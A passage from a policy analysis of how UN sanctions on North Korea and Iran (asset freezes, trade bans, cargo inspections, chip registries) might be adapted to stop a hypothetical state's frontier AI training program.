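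AI researchers also move around far more than weapons designers, who mostly work in closed government laboratories. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Much of the most valuable knowledge is practical experience that never appears in a paper, and researchers take it with them when they change jobs.

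The closest existing counterpart to paragraph 8(c) is a US rule that restricts skilled people's work rather than students' education. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license, even if no American goods were involved. The lithography company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

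Governments can also pay experts to stay where they are. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and others founded the International Science and Technology Center, which began work in 1994 and gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who lose their work under a treaty. Matching an AI researcher's salary would cost much more than supporting a former Soviet physicist did in the 1990s, but there would be fewer people to pay.

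### Academic freedom and safety research

Academic freedom is a stronger objection to Article VIII than to the UN clauses, which leave foreign scientists free to study what they like among themselves. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the ban would be narrow and has precedents. In 1975, for example, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

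The precedents are mixed. American courts have never settled whether the government may suppress nuclear information that private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. Cryptography is a more worrying comparison because, like AI, it is mathematics and software with a large civilian market. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996. Programmers got around the rule by printing the code of the encryption program PGP as a book and shipping it abroad.

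A law could deter most people without stopping everyone. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier AI research would reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because companies and investors would leave the field. He calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could use the monitoring needed to enforce such a law for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. That danger is greatest with methods such as software on researchers' computers and much smaller with whistleblower programs.

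Discrimination is the easier objection to answer. Article VIII restricts a kind of research regardless of who does it, as the revised Dutch rule does. A Security Council measure against a single outlier state would be more likely to name that state's nationals, as the clauses on Iran and North Korea did. The Council could avoid this by banning help to the program and leaving the state's citizens free to study elsewhere.

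A broad ban on cooperation could also cut off work that makes AI safer. The draft treaty depends on such work because Scher and colleagues would keep its limits until researchers had a record of successfully aligning AI systems (getting them to act as people intend). But safety research and capability research overlap. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as a way to align them, and it also helped turn them into popular products. Officials would therefore often have to guess in advance whether a project was safe to share.

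Resolution 1737 limited the IAEA's technical aid to Iran but allowed it to continue for safety, medicine, food and agriculture. An AI resolution could likewise exempt accident reports, tests for dangerous abilities and advice on protecting models from theft, as long as a committee received advance notice. Joint work on new training methods should remain banned even if it is meant to improve safety, because the recipient could use the results for any purpose.

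### What a ban would deny the example program

The state with 20,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 200 capable people, judging by the 199 authors on DeepSeek-V3's technical report. Barring its students from foreign universities would be mostly pointless, since a degree takes years and the program could finish a large training run in weeks. A clause modeled on paragraph 8(c) would do more by forbidding foreigners to install the chips, repair them or advise on their use. Because the clause would cover other countries' nationals as well as their territory, it would apply even to a foreign engineer who had already moved to the sanctioned state.

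Large clusters need this kind of help constantly. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, most of them from hardware faults. At the same rate, the example program's cluster would be interrupted more than nine times a day. Meta's software recovered from nearly all the interruptions with little human effort, but experienced engineers had to write it, and broken parts still needed replacing. A program without outside support would probably waste a good deal of computing time at first, and less as its own engineers learned.

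## From asset freezes to bans on whole sectors

A weapons program needs money and companies that can spend it abroad. The Security Council's first financial sanctions on Iran and North Korea froze the assets of named people and companies. In 2016 and 2017, the Council banned most of North Korea's trade.

### How a name gets onto the list

A government that wants to put a company on the North Korea sanctions list writes to the chair of the sanctions committee, explaining what the company has done and giving identifying details such as other names, addresses and bank account numbers. The chair circulates the proposal to all 15 members. They have five working days to object, or as few as two in urgent cases, and members that don't respond are taken to consent, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet*. A member that wants more time can place a hold, normally for up to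 six months, with a possible extension of three. One member can therefore delay a listing for nine months and then block it. The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to UNSC Resolution 1737* set the same five-day and two-day deadlines for the Iran committee.

The Council can also list names itself, in an annex to a resolution. An elected member can block a name in the committee but has no veto in the Council. Resolution 2397 listed 16 people in an annex, 14 of them representatives of North Korean banks abroad.

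Every government must then freeze whatever the listed person or company owns on its territory. The owner keeps the property but can't use or sell it, and nobody may send the owner more money. The freeze covers "assets of every kind", including ships, that the owner could use to obtain money, goods or services. Governments can release money for basic expenses such as food, rent and legal fees.

Banks do most of the practical work of enforcing asset freezes. They compare customers and payments with the list, block any matches and report them to the authorities. In November 2017 Zambia's central bank ordered the country's financial institutions to report every account, asset and transaction linked to listed North Koreans. The reports were due within ten working days of the end of each month, according to the Bank of Zambia's *UN Security Council Resolution 2371 (2017) and 2375 (2017)* (2017).

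The North Korea list had 80 people and 75 entities (companies, banks and government bodies) in June 2026, according to Sanctions Intel's *UN DPRK (North Korea) Sanctions Committee (Resolution 1718)*. The restored Iran list has 43 people and 78 entities, according to a UN note that Iran International obtained. The UN brought that list back as it stood before July 2015, so it again included Qasem Soleimani, the Iranian general the United States had killed in January 2020.

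### Why front companies outran the lists

In April 2009 the North Korea committee listed the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation, the country's main arms dealer, and Tanchon Commercial Bank, which handled the dealer's money. Both then relied on unlisted North Korean banks. The annexes to resolution 2270, reproduced in the Philippine Bureau of Customs' *United Nations Security Council Res. No. 2270 (2016)* (2016), describe two of these banks. Daedong Credit Bank had carried out hundreds of transactions worth millions of dollars for the dealer and Tanchon since at least 2007. Tanchon had also moved probably millions of dollars through the Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation.

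The United States sanctioned Kwangson in August 2009, four months after the UN listed Tanchon, but the UN did not list Kwangson until March 2016. Governments knew about the bank, so the delay probably came from the need for agreement in the Security Council.

Replacing a trading company is even easier than finding another bank. In many places, registering a company with a new name and a local director takes a few days and a few hundred dollars. The asset freeze also covers unlisted companies that a listed one owns or controls, but a bank has to discover the connection first.

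Resolution 2270 made the sanctions depend less on a list of names. Under paragraph 32, states had to freeze the foreign assets of any North Korean government or ruling party body they judged to be associated with the weapons programs, whether or not it was listed. They also had 90 days to close North Korean bank branches on their territory and end correspondent relationships, in which banks hold accounts with each other to make payments across borders. The Council told the committee to add new aliases and front companies to its list within 45 days, and then to update it every year.

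The committee has not listed a new person or company since 2018, but national lists have kept growing. In November 2025 the United States added eight people and two entities to its lists on North Korea and cybercrime, according to Global Sanctions' *US adds entries to DPRK & cyber sanctions lists* (2025). One of the entities was a computer company accused of sending IT workers to China. Foreign banks often follow the American lists because the banks need access to dollars, but other governments have no duty to enforce those lists.

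### The bans of 2016 and 2017

North Korea carried out its fourth nuclear test on January 6, 2016, and launched a long-range rocket a month later. On March 2 the Council adopted resolution 2270, which banned North Korean exports of gold, titanium ore, vanadium ore and rare earths. It also banned exports of coal, iron and iron ore, but states could keep buying these three "exclusively for livelihood purposes" if the trade did not fund the weapons programs. The resolution did not define "livelihood" or explain how a buyer should check that a purchase qualified.

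Governments treated the exception very differently. The Philippine Bureau of Customs left it out of the summary it sent to its officers. China, which bought nearly all of North Korea's coal, relied on the exception, and its imports of that coal rose from 19.6 million tons in 2015 to about 22.5 million in 2016. 38 North's *Recycling the Playbook* (2016) argues that the exception, which critics called a loophole, was "a key and deliberate feature for Beijing".

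After North Korea's fifth nuclear test that September, the United States and China negotiated for three months, Newsweek Pakistan reported. The resulting resolution 2321 of November 30 replaced the exception for coal with a yearly cap of $400,870,018 or 7.5 million tons, whichever was lower. At about $53 a ton, the two limits allowed the same sales. Above that price, North Korea would reach the dollar limit first. At $80 a ton, for example, it could sell only about 5 million tons, so the cap limited its coal income even when prices rose. Resolution 2321 also banned exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc, and it was meant to cut export revenue by more than a quarter, according to *UN Security Council Imposes New Sanctions on North Korea* (Howard, 2016).

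In addition to the annual cap on North Korean coal exports, the UN Security Council set a separate limit of about 1 million tons for December 2016. China alone bought roughly twice that amount. In February 2017, China suspended its purchases for the rest of the year.

Resolution 2356 of June 2017 only added names to the list. In July, North Korea tested its first two intercontinental missiles, and on August 5 the Council adopted resolution 2371, which replaced the coal cap with a full ban. It also banned exports of iron, lead and seafood. The United States expected these bans to cost North Korea about $1 billion a year, a third of its export income.

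North Korea conducted its sixth and largest nuclear test in early September. Eight days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375 (2017)* banned the country's textile exports, which had earned roughly $750 million a year. It also limited oil supplies to the country for the first time and required states to stop issuing work permits to North Koreans. States had 120 days to close joint ventures with North Koreans unless the sanctions committee approved them.

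North Korea launched a third intercontinental missile on November 28. On December 22, the UN Security Council responded with *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, which cut the limit on refined oil by three-quarters to 500,000 barrels a year, or about three liters for each North Korean. The resolution also banned most of the country's remaining exports, including farm products, wood and machinery. London Korean Links' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017) puts the value of these exports at $264 million in 2016, nearly 10 percent of the total. Earlier resolutions had covered around 90 percent of exports.

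| Text | Refined oil allowed per year | Crude oil allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 2375 (September 2017) | 2 million barrels | No more than each supplier had sent in the previous 12 months |
| Resolution 2397 (December 2017) | 500,000 barrels | 4 million barrels or 525,000 tons |
| American draft, vetoed in May 2022 | 375,000 barrels | 3 million barrels or 393,750 tons |

Resolution 2397 also gave governments 24 months to send home nearly all North Koreans earning money on their territory. The deadline passed in December 2019, but many never left. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 governments, has monitored the sanctions outside the UN since 2024. Its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans still work in at least 17 countries. Most are in China. Russia has 15,000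 to 30,000, some of whom build military drones. It brings in workers on student visas.

The highest estimate is almost three times the lowest, so the total is very uncertain. The 11 governments also rely partly on their own intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. But even by their lower estimate, the workers earned the North Korean government $450 million in 2025, more than the 2016 cap allowed in annual coal sales.

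### The machinery ban already covers AI chips

Paragraph 7 of resolution 2397 bans supplying North Korea with "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". These Harmonized System (HS) customs codes cover computers, including servers (8471), many computer parts (8473), and chips (8542). The UN has therefore banned the supply of AI hardware to North Korea since December 2017, nearly five years before the United States wrote its first export-control entry for AI chips.

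The codes are the more precise part of the text, although a seller might argue that a server is not "industrial machinery". The paragraph's only exception is for spare parts for civilian passenger aircraft. The ban applies to even a single graphics card, and it has no performance limit for a chip designer to get around.

The ban is also very broad. Together with the bans on vehicles and metals in the same paragraph, it covers goods that made up about 30 percent of North Korea's imports in 2016, worth nearly $1.2 billion, according to London Korean Links. The UN sanctions on Iran include no such ban. They cover a server bound for Iran only if it matches an entry on a control list or falls under the catch-all clause.

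The machinery ban deals with goods, so it does not clearly stop a foreign company from renting computing power to a North Korean customer over the internet. The asset freeze might, if the customer is on the list or works for the weapons programs. A lawyer could argue that computing time is an economic resource because the customer can use it to mine cryptocurrency, but the Council has never settled the question.

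### Why China and Russia agreed, and why they stopped

China handled about nine-tenths of North Korea's foreign trade, so the bans could do little without Chinese cooperation. China had reason to be angry, since North Korea was testing nuclear bombs less than 100 kilometers from the Chinese border. The United States was also threatening military action and had begun to penalize Chinese banks that dealt with North Korea. Chinese leaders could reasonably see UN sanctions, which they could help write, as better than either.

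China and Russia also won exceptions. The joint venture ban exempted Chinese-North Korean hydroelectric projects, and several resolutions let Russia keep shipping its own coal through the North Korean port of Rajin. In September 2017 the United States proposed a complete oil embargo and an asset freeze on North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, but dropped both to get the votes for resolution 2375. The crude oil cap in resolution 2397 roughly matched what China was already thought to supply.

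The agreement ended publicly on May 26, 2022, when China and Russia vetoed an American draft that the other 13 members supported. The draft (UN Security Council, *United States of America*, 2022) followed North Korea's test of another intercontinental missile in March. It would have lowered the oil limits and banned both tobacco sales to North Korea and purchases of its IT services. It would also have applied the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists in their "most recent versions", so the group's updates would have bound every state without a committee vote.

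China and Russia argued that more sanctions would hurt civilians and make talks harder. In 2019 and 2021 they had proposed easing the sanctions, partly because North Korea had paused its nuclear and long-range missile tests in 2018 and received no relief from the Council. Their complaint was fair, but North Korea had resumed long-range tests by 2022, and the Council had committed in resolution 2397 to further oil cuts if it did.

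Russia's reasons probably changed over time. *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the American think tank CSIS, attributes Russia's later hostility toward the sanctions to the war in Ukraine, for which North Korea sent more than 10,000 containers of munitions and other military equipment. This explanation fits Russia's behavior in 2024 better than its veto in May 2022, which came before the known arms shipments. By May 2022, though, the invasion had already wrecked Russia's relations with the United States.

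In April 2026 the UN's political affairs chief told the Council that North Korea had begun a new five-year military plan in violation of several resolutions, according to UN News' *DPRK Korea* (2026). The Council has not tightened the sanctions since 2017.

### Harm to civilians and aid work

Each of the main resolutions states that the Council does not intend to harm civilians, but the broad trade bans made such harm hard to avoid. A clean-water project, for example, needs pumps (customs code 84), steel pipes (73) and perhaps a truck (87), and resolution 2397 bans all of them. Hospital sterilizers also fall under code 84. The textile ban led to job losses in an industry that mainly employed women.

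Aid groups also had trouble moving money. When the Council listed North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank in August 2017, it expressly allowed payments through the bank for humanitarian work. Foreign banks still refused many of these payments because they would earn little and could lose a great deal by making a mistake. UN agencies lost their regular banking channel that year and had to rely on cash.

The best-known estimate of the sanctions' harm to civilians comes from *The Human Costs and Gendered Impact of Sanctions on North Korea*, which the campaign Korea Peace Now commissioned in 2019. The report estimated that delays and funding shortfalls in UN aid programs led to 3,968 deaths in 2018, most of them among children under five. The researchers calculated how many more lives fully funded programs would have saved, rather than counting recorded deaths. Sanctions were probably responsible for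 only some of these deaths, because donors had other reasons to give less to North Korea, but the estimate leaves out harm from lost jobs and income.

Broader statistics are inconclusive. Resolution 2397 cites a UN finding that 41 percent of North Koreans were undernourished, but that figure predates the harshest bans. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018, while rice prices in its markets stayed fairly steady. In January 2020 the government closed the border because of the pandemic, and the closure cut trade and aid more sharply than the sanctions had. The last international UN staff left in March 2021. Researchers cannot easily separate the effects of sanctions from those of the closure or the government's spending on weapons.

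The Council responded with exemptions. Paragraph 25 of resolution 2397 lets the committee exempt aid from any of the sanctions, case by case. The UN Security Council's *Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7* (2018) explained how to apply, but any member could delay a request, and aid groups complained in 2018 that the United States was doing so. In December 2022 the Council went further with resolution 2664, which exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in all UN sanctions regimes. The committee added this to its guidelines in June 2023, according to the United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Approves Updates to Implementation Notice* (2023). Resolution 2664 mainly helps with payments, so an aid group that wants to send a water pump still needs the committee's approval.

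### Freezing the assets of the example program

An asset freeze would be most useful against the example program while it was still buying chips. At 2025 prices, 20,000 H100s cost about $625 million. If the state divided the purchase among 20 front companies, each would pay around $31 million for 1,000 chips. A newly registered trading company that moves that much money should attract a bank's attention, especially if the Council has told banks what to look for.

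Once the chips arrived, the state would no longer need the front companies and could let them close. The data center's operator would be a better target because it has a building, staff and running costs. Once listed, it could not use ordinary banks to pay foreign contractors or buy spare parts. A lender would need permission to advance more money or collect repayments, so the risk of a listing might deter it from lending at all. But a government that pays from its own budget may not need a lender. The Council could reach that government's money abroad with a clause like paragraph 32 of resolution 2270, which freezes, without naming them, the assets of government bodies associated with a program.

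American controls on AI chips have run into the same problem with names. In March 2023, the United States put the Chinese server maker Inspur on its Entity List, which names foreign companies that cannot receive certain American goods without a license. It did not add six Inspur subsidiaries until two years later. In September 2025, the government extended the list's restrictions to all companies at least half owned by a listed one, but suspended this rule six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China.

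### What a sectoral ban would cost

The Council could also ban a whole branch of trade with the state. Its bans on North Korea's exports were mainly meant to reduce the money available for weapons. This made sense for a country that earned less than $3 billion from exports in 2016, since the $625 million cost of the chips would have been nearly a quarter of that. For a richer state that exported $100 billion worth of goods a year, the chips would cost only 0.6 percent of export earnings.

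Banning imports of transformers, cables and generators would be more direct, but the example program needs very little of the state's electricity. If the state has 50 million people and uses electricity at the world's average rate, it draws about 20,000 megawatts. The 20,000 chips, with their servers and cooling, would draw around 30 megawatts, or 0.15 percent of the total, which the existing grid could supply. The ban would therefore leave the data center running, while hospitals and factories waited for repairs after every breakdown.

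A ban on all semiconductors would cover AI chips, but also the chips in cars, phones, bank cards, washing machines and pacemakers. The industry sold about 1.15 trillion semiconductors in 2021, roughly 145 for every person on Earth. At that rate, the state would need about 7 billion a year, or about 350,000 for each AI chip in the program.

Cutting off foreign cloud services would disrupt banks, universities and companies that keep their records and email on rented servers, but the example program could continue on its own chips. A narrower ban on renting out AI chips would be more sensible, because it would stop the state from renting substitutes for hardware it could no longer import and would let ordinary users keep their email.

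The countries applying the sanctions would also lose money. Machinery, electronics, vehicles and metals made up 30 percent of North Korea's imports. If the state imported $100 billion worth of goods a year and these goods made up the same share, a ban like the one in resolution 2397 would cost foreign suppliers $30 billion in annual sales, 48 times the price of the chips. The ban on North Korea cost suppliers nearly $1.2 billion a year, and most of the loss fell on China. Governments would be much less willing to give up $30 billion, so the Council would be unlikely to approve such a ban unless the danger seemed extreme.

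A more realistic measure would ban only AI chips above a performance limit and the rental of large numbers of them. Customs codes alone could not do this, because code 8471 covers a school's laptop as well as an AI server. The Council would need a technical test like the one in American law, which customs officers would find harder to apply than a code. It should also write the exemptions for hospitals and aid groups into the same resolution, because the North Korea committee took more than seven months after the machinery ban to tell aid groups how to apply for exemptions.

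## Inspecting cargo and stopping ships

A trade ban does little if nobody checks the cargo. In 2006, the Security Council asked states to inspect North Korean cargo. By 2017, it required them to inspect all of it and to impound suspect ships, but it never authorized any state to board a ship by force on the high seas.

### From a request to a duty

A country can search merchant ships in its own ports. On the high seas, which belong to no country, a ship is normally subject only to the authority of its flag state, the country where it is registered. A foreign navy needs the flag state's consent to search the ship, with a few exceptions such as piracy.

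| Resolution | In ports and on land | On the high seas |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | States may inspect cargo, and the Council asks them to do so "as necessary" | No specific rule |
| 1874 (June 2009) | The Council asks states to inspect cargo they have reasonable grounds to suspect; they must seize banned goods they find | States may inspect with the flag state's consent; a flag state that refuses must send the ship to a port |
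| 2094 (March 2013) | States must inspect cargo they have reasonable grounds to suspect | No change |
| 2270 (March 2016) | States must inspect all cargo to and from North Korea | No change |
| 2375 (September 2017) | No change | A ship that escapes inspection may lose its registration |
| 2397 (December 2017) | States must impound suspect ships in port and may impound them in territorial waters | No change |

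The first clause was weaker than news reports suggested. Opinio Juris' *Did the Security Council Authorize the U.S. to Blockade North Korea?* (2006) concluded a day after the vote that resolution 1718 gave states a right to inspect cargo, but probably no right to blockade North Korea. The United States already had a framework for stopping weapons shipments, the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members agree to help one another search suspect cargo. But the Singapore research institute RSIS (2006) pointed out that North Korea's neighbors China and South Korea did not belong to it.

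The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1874* (2009) also made long voyages harder. It requires states to refuse fuel and supplies to a North Korean ship if they have reasonable grounds to believe it carries banned goods. The exceptions are ships that need the fuel or supplies for humanitarian reasons and ships that have already been inspected. The resolution does not define "reasonable grounds", so a government that didn't want to search a ship could say it had too little information. Takeuchi attributes many such gaps to compromises among the Council's members.

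Resolution 2270 requires states to check all cargo on their territory that is going to or from North Korea. *New UN and US sanctions on North Korea* (King's College London, 2016) calls this duty the most important of the new measures. It covers airports, free trade zones and goods in transit, as well as anything North Koreans have brokered, wherever the goods are going. States must also close their ports to ships they have reasonable grounds to believe are carrying banned goods, except in an emergency or for an inspection.

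In resolution 2375, the UN Security Council spelled out what happens when a state suspects a ship on the high seas:

1. The state asks the flag state for permission to inspect. Only warships and other clearly marked government ships or aircraft may carry out the inspection.
2. If the flag state refuses, it must order the ship to a convenient port, where local officials inspect it.
3. If the flag state does neither, or the ship disobeys, the state that made the request reports this to the sanctions committee, which considers putting the ship on its list.
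4. If the committee lists the ship, the flag state must remove it from its register immediately.

This procedure puts pressure on countries such as Panama that register thousands of foreign-owned ships and want to protect their reputations. It is much less effective when the ship flies North Korea's own flag, because North Korea will not consent and has no reason to deregister its own ship. The committee also decides by consensus, so the cargo will usually have arrived long before the committee acts.

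UN Security Council Resolution 2397 concentrated on ports and the companies that ships depend on. It requires states to deregister ships they reasonably suspect of violations and to stop their companies from insuring those ships. A state that suspects an illicit shipment can ask other governments for shipping records, and they must answer "as promptly as possible".

The clauses on Iran were milder than those on North Korea. Resolution 1929 of 2010 called on states to inspect suspect cargo in their territory and noted that they could ask to inspect ships at sea. A flag state that refused had no duty to send the ship to a port.

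### Why the Council did not authorize force

The Council adopted these measures under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which excludes armed force. Article 42 permits force, including blockades, and the Council has let navies use force in other cases. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, resolution 665 let navies stop ships in the region to enforce the embargo on Iraq. In 2016 the Council let states search ships off Libya for illegal arms without the flag state's consent, as long as they first tried in good faith to get it.

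China and Russia would not accept forced boardings off the Korean coast, where one could have started a war with a nuclear-armed state. North Korea said in 2009 that it would treat any attempt to stop its ships as an act of war. The Nautilus Institute's *UNSC Anti-North Korea Resolution a Recipe for Conflict?* called even the consent-based clauses of resolution 1874 "a recipe for conflict". No such conflict has followed so far, probably because navies did not board ships that resisted. The American draft of resolution 2375 would have allowed "all necessary measures" to inspect listed ships at sea, but the United States dropped the phrase along with the proposed oil embargo.

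An encounter in May 2011 showed that a navy could turn back a ship even when it could not board it. An American destroyer approached the *Light*, a cargo ship that US officials suspected of carrying missile technology to Myanmar. Belize, its flag state, had agreed to an inspection, but the North Korean captain refused to let the Americans aboard. The destroyer followed the *Light*, which turned around after several days and went home. Nobody ever proved what it was carrying.

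### Three ships

Panama stopped the *Chong Chon Gang* in July 2013 as it approached the canal from Cuba. The crew resisted officials, who suspected the ship was carrying drugs. The officials found about 240 tons of weapons under more than 200,000 bags of sugar. The cargo included two air defense systems, missile parts, two MiG-21 fighters and 15 aircraft engines, according to Seatrade Maritime. Although the ship flew North Korea's flag, Panama did not need anyone's consent to stop it because it was in Panamanian waters.

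Cuba said that the weapons were obsolete and that North Korea was going to repair and return them. The panel of experts concluded that the shipment still violated the sanctions. Resolution 2270 later made explicit that the arms ban covers goods sent for repair, whoever owns them. Panama released the ship in early 2014 after its owners paid a fine of about $693,000.

The committee listed the ship's operator, Ocean Maritime Management, that July. The company renamed most of its ships, so in March 2016 the Council identified them individually in a resolution. The Arms Control Association's *States Adopt New North Korea Sanctions* reports that the resolution put 31 ships under the asset freeze. Less than three weeks later, the committee removed four from the list at China's request.

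In August 2016, Egypt found a larger load of ammunition on the *Jie Shun*, a Cambodian-flagged ship with a North Korean crew that was heading for the Suez Canal. After a tip from the United States, Egyptian officials searched the ship and found about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under 2,300 tons of iron ore. The documents described the crates as parts for underwater pumps. In 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that the buyers were Egyptian. Egypt's government denied this, but if the report is right, Egypt was itself the customer and would have had little reason to search the ship without the American tip.

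In April 2018 Indonesia detained the *Wise Honest*, one of North Korea's largest cargo ships, with about 25,500 tons of coal aboard, worth roughly $3 million. In May 2019 the United States announced that it had taken the ship from Indonesian custody, the first American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship for sanctions violations. It acted under American law, and prosecutors said that the ship's operators had sent more than $750,000 through an American bank in connection with the voyage. An American court approved the forfeiture and the government sold the ship. In the meantime, an Indonesian court had let a broker load the coal onto another vessel.

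All three seizures took place in the inspecting state's own waters or ports. Each state searched because it had a tip or suspected something else, not as a routine check.

### Coal and oil at sea

North Korea responded by avoiding foreign ports. A tanker or coal carrier meets another ship at sea, often at night, to transfer cargo. The receiving ship can then enter port with documents that give a false origin. Resolution 2375 bans such transfers with North Korean ships, but enforcement depends on the governments of the people and ships involved.

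Many of the ships also hide their identity. Large merchant ships must carry a transmitter that broadcasts their name, position and registration number. Crews switch it off or broadcast another ship's details, and owners change the ships' names and flags. Since 2018, warships and patrol aircraft from several countries have watched the seas around Korea and photographed transfers. The patrols rarely try to stop the transfers, because the flag-state rule still applies.

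The best figures come from the UN panel of experts, which relied partly on governments' intelligence. Its March 2020 report includes one government's estimate that North Korea exported 3.7 million tons of coal, worth $370 million, between January and August 2019, despite a complete ban. That is about 145 loads the size of the *Wise Honest*'s, or 18 a month. North Korean ships transferred about 2.8 million tons of the coal to Chinese barges.

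Oil is harder to measure because an observer can count the tankers but cannot see how full they are. The United States told the panel that tankers had brought North Korea up to 3.89 million barrels of refined oil in the first ten months of 2019, assuming they were 90 percent full. If they were a third full, the total would be about 1.4 million barrels, still nearly three times the annual limit of 500,000.

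North Korea no longer needs to conceal some of this trade. Its tankers have been loading oil at a Russian port since March 2024, and by November of that year satellite images suggested they had taken more than a million barrels. Requiring governments to inspect ships in their ports doesn't stop these shipments when the government responsible for the inspections is also supplying the oil.

### What 20,000 chips weigh

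A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 170 kilograms in its packaging. The example program would need 2,500 of these servers to hold its 20,000 chips, so the shipment would weigh about 425 tons, excluding network and cooling equipment. That is one-sixtieth as much as the coal aboard the *Wise Honest* weighed. But the servers would be worth nearly $1,500 a kilogram, compared with about 12 cents for the coal.

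Because of this difference, inspectors would have to catch a larger share of the example program's shipments than of North Korea's. North Korea had to ship coal month after month to earn a few hundred million dollars, and each voyage gave other governments another chance to find it. Stopping 90 percent of that coal would take away most of the income. The example program could bring in everything it needed without repeat shipments, so a training run could begin if inspectors missed a single large delivery of servers.

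Owners of such expensive goods can also afford to send them by air. A Boeing 777 freighter carries a little over 100 tons, so five flights would be enough for the 2,500 servers. The *Wise Honest* was at sea for more than two weeks before Indonesia detained it, but a cargo plane can cross Asia in less than a day. A government that learns of a flight on the day it leaves has little time to act.

States have stronger legal powers over aircraft than over ships, however. A state controls the airspace above its territory, and resolution 2270 requires states to refuse takeoff, landing and overflight to a plane they have reasonable grounds to believe is carrying banned goods. They can let it through if it lands for inspection. In December 2009 Thailand found 35 tons of North Korean weapons on a plane that had stopped in Bangkok for fuel. A modern freighter on a shorter route might not need to stop,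 and the countries it flew over would have to know about the cargo in advance to refuse overflight.

The rule that states must inspect all cargo would also be hard to copy. Inspecting everything is feasible for North Korea because it trades so little and nearly all of its trade passes through China and Russia. A state that imported $100 billion worth of goods a year would receive thousands of containers a day through many countries, and customs services typically open only a few percent of containers. Computers are among the most common goods in world trade, and an AI server looks much like any other server until someone opens it and identifies the processors.

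The duty to inspect also covers only cargo that officials can connect to the target. If the papers name a buyer in a third country, customs officers in the exporting country have no reason to treat the shipment as sanctioned cargo. The goods may sit in a warehouse or a working data center for months before they move on to the target.

Renting chips in a foreign data center would avoid customs, so a sanctions resolution would also need to require data centers to identify large customers.

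### Chip-smuggling cases

American prosecutions over chip exports to China are the best public evidence of how smugglers might evade an AI embargo. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five cases with 14 defendants. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but the other claims are still allegations.

The cases have much in common with the sanctioned ships. In a Florida case, the buyer was registered as a real estate company but, prosecutors say, had never completed a property deal. In a Texas case, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a brand that doesn't exist. In a California case, shipments were addressed to Malaysia or Singapore. Their papers appeared valid when they left because exports to those countries did not then need a license.

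The largest case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged company co-founder Wally Liaw, former Taiwan office head Steven Chang and broker Willy Sun with conspiring to divert servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors valued the servers involved at about $2.5 billion. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy 80,000 H100s, four times the example program's stock. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is still at large, and Sun pleaded guilty in November. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

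According to the indictment, Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. If each real server held eight chips, this one alleged scheme would have diverted nearly 16,900 chips, almost as many as the example program needs. Prosecutors also say that people working with Sun switched serial-number labels before a US government inspection that December.

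On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the diversion was done for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, and its customers. Other governments have also brought cases. EconoTimes reports that in August prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips had reached China.

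Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, seven times the example program's total. The range is wide because they had to work from news reports, resale listings and interviews, but even the lowest figure is half of what the example program needs.

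Chips are easier to smuggle into China than they would be into most outlier states. China has thousands of companies that want chips, an enormous electronics trade that can hide them, and a government that does not want to enforce American controls. Under the agreement in the example, the Chinese government would help enforce the ban. A smaller state would probably find smuggling harder than Chinese buyers have, but it would also need far fewer chips.

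### Registries and location checks

Since chips are easy to move and hard to recognize, a chip registry like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could partly replace border searches. Inspectors would visit data centers and compare the chips there with the records. A shortage would itself be a warning, as it is in the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material.

Scher and Thiergart think that governments could start physical inspections immediately, with security cameras to show that chips stay where they are. This would be difficult because every country with a large data center would have to let inspectors in. Concentrating chips in fewer countries would make it easier.

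The Super Micro case suggests that inspectors need to do more than count boxes. They need to switch on a sample of the servers and check the chips' identities electronically, and their visits should be unannounced. The IAEA learned a similar lesson and has long used short-notice inspections. If 2,000 servers disappeared, a working registry would show their last legal owner and the country responsible for that owner. The Council would then know whom to question even if nobody had seen the shipment leave.

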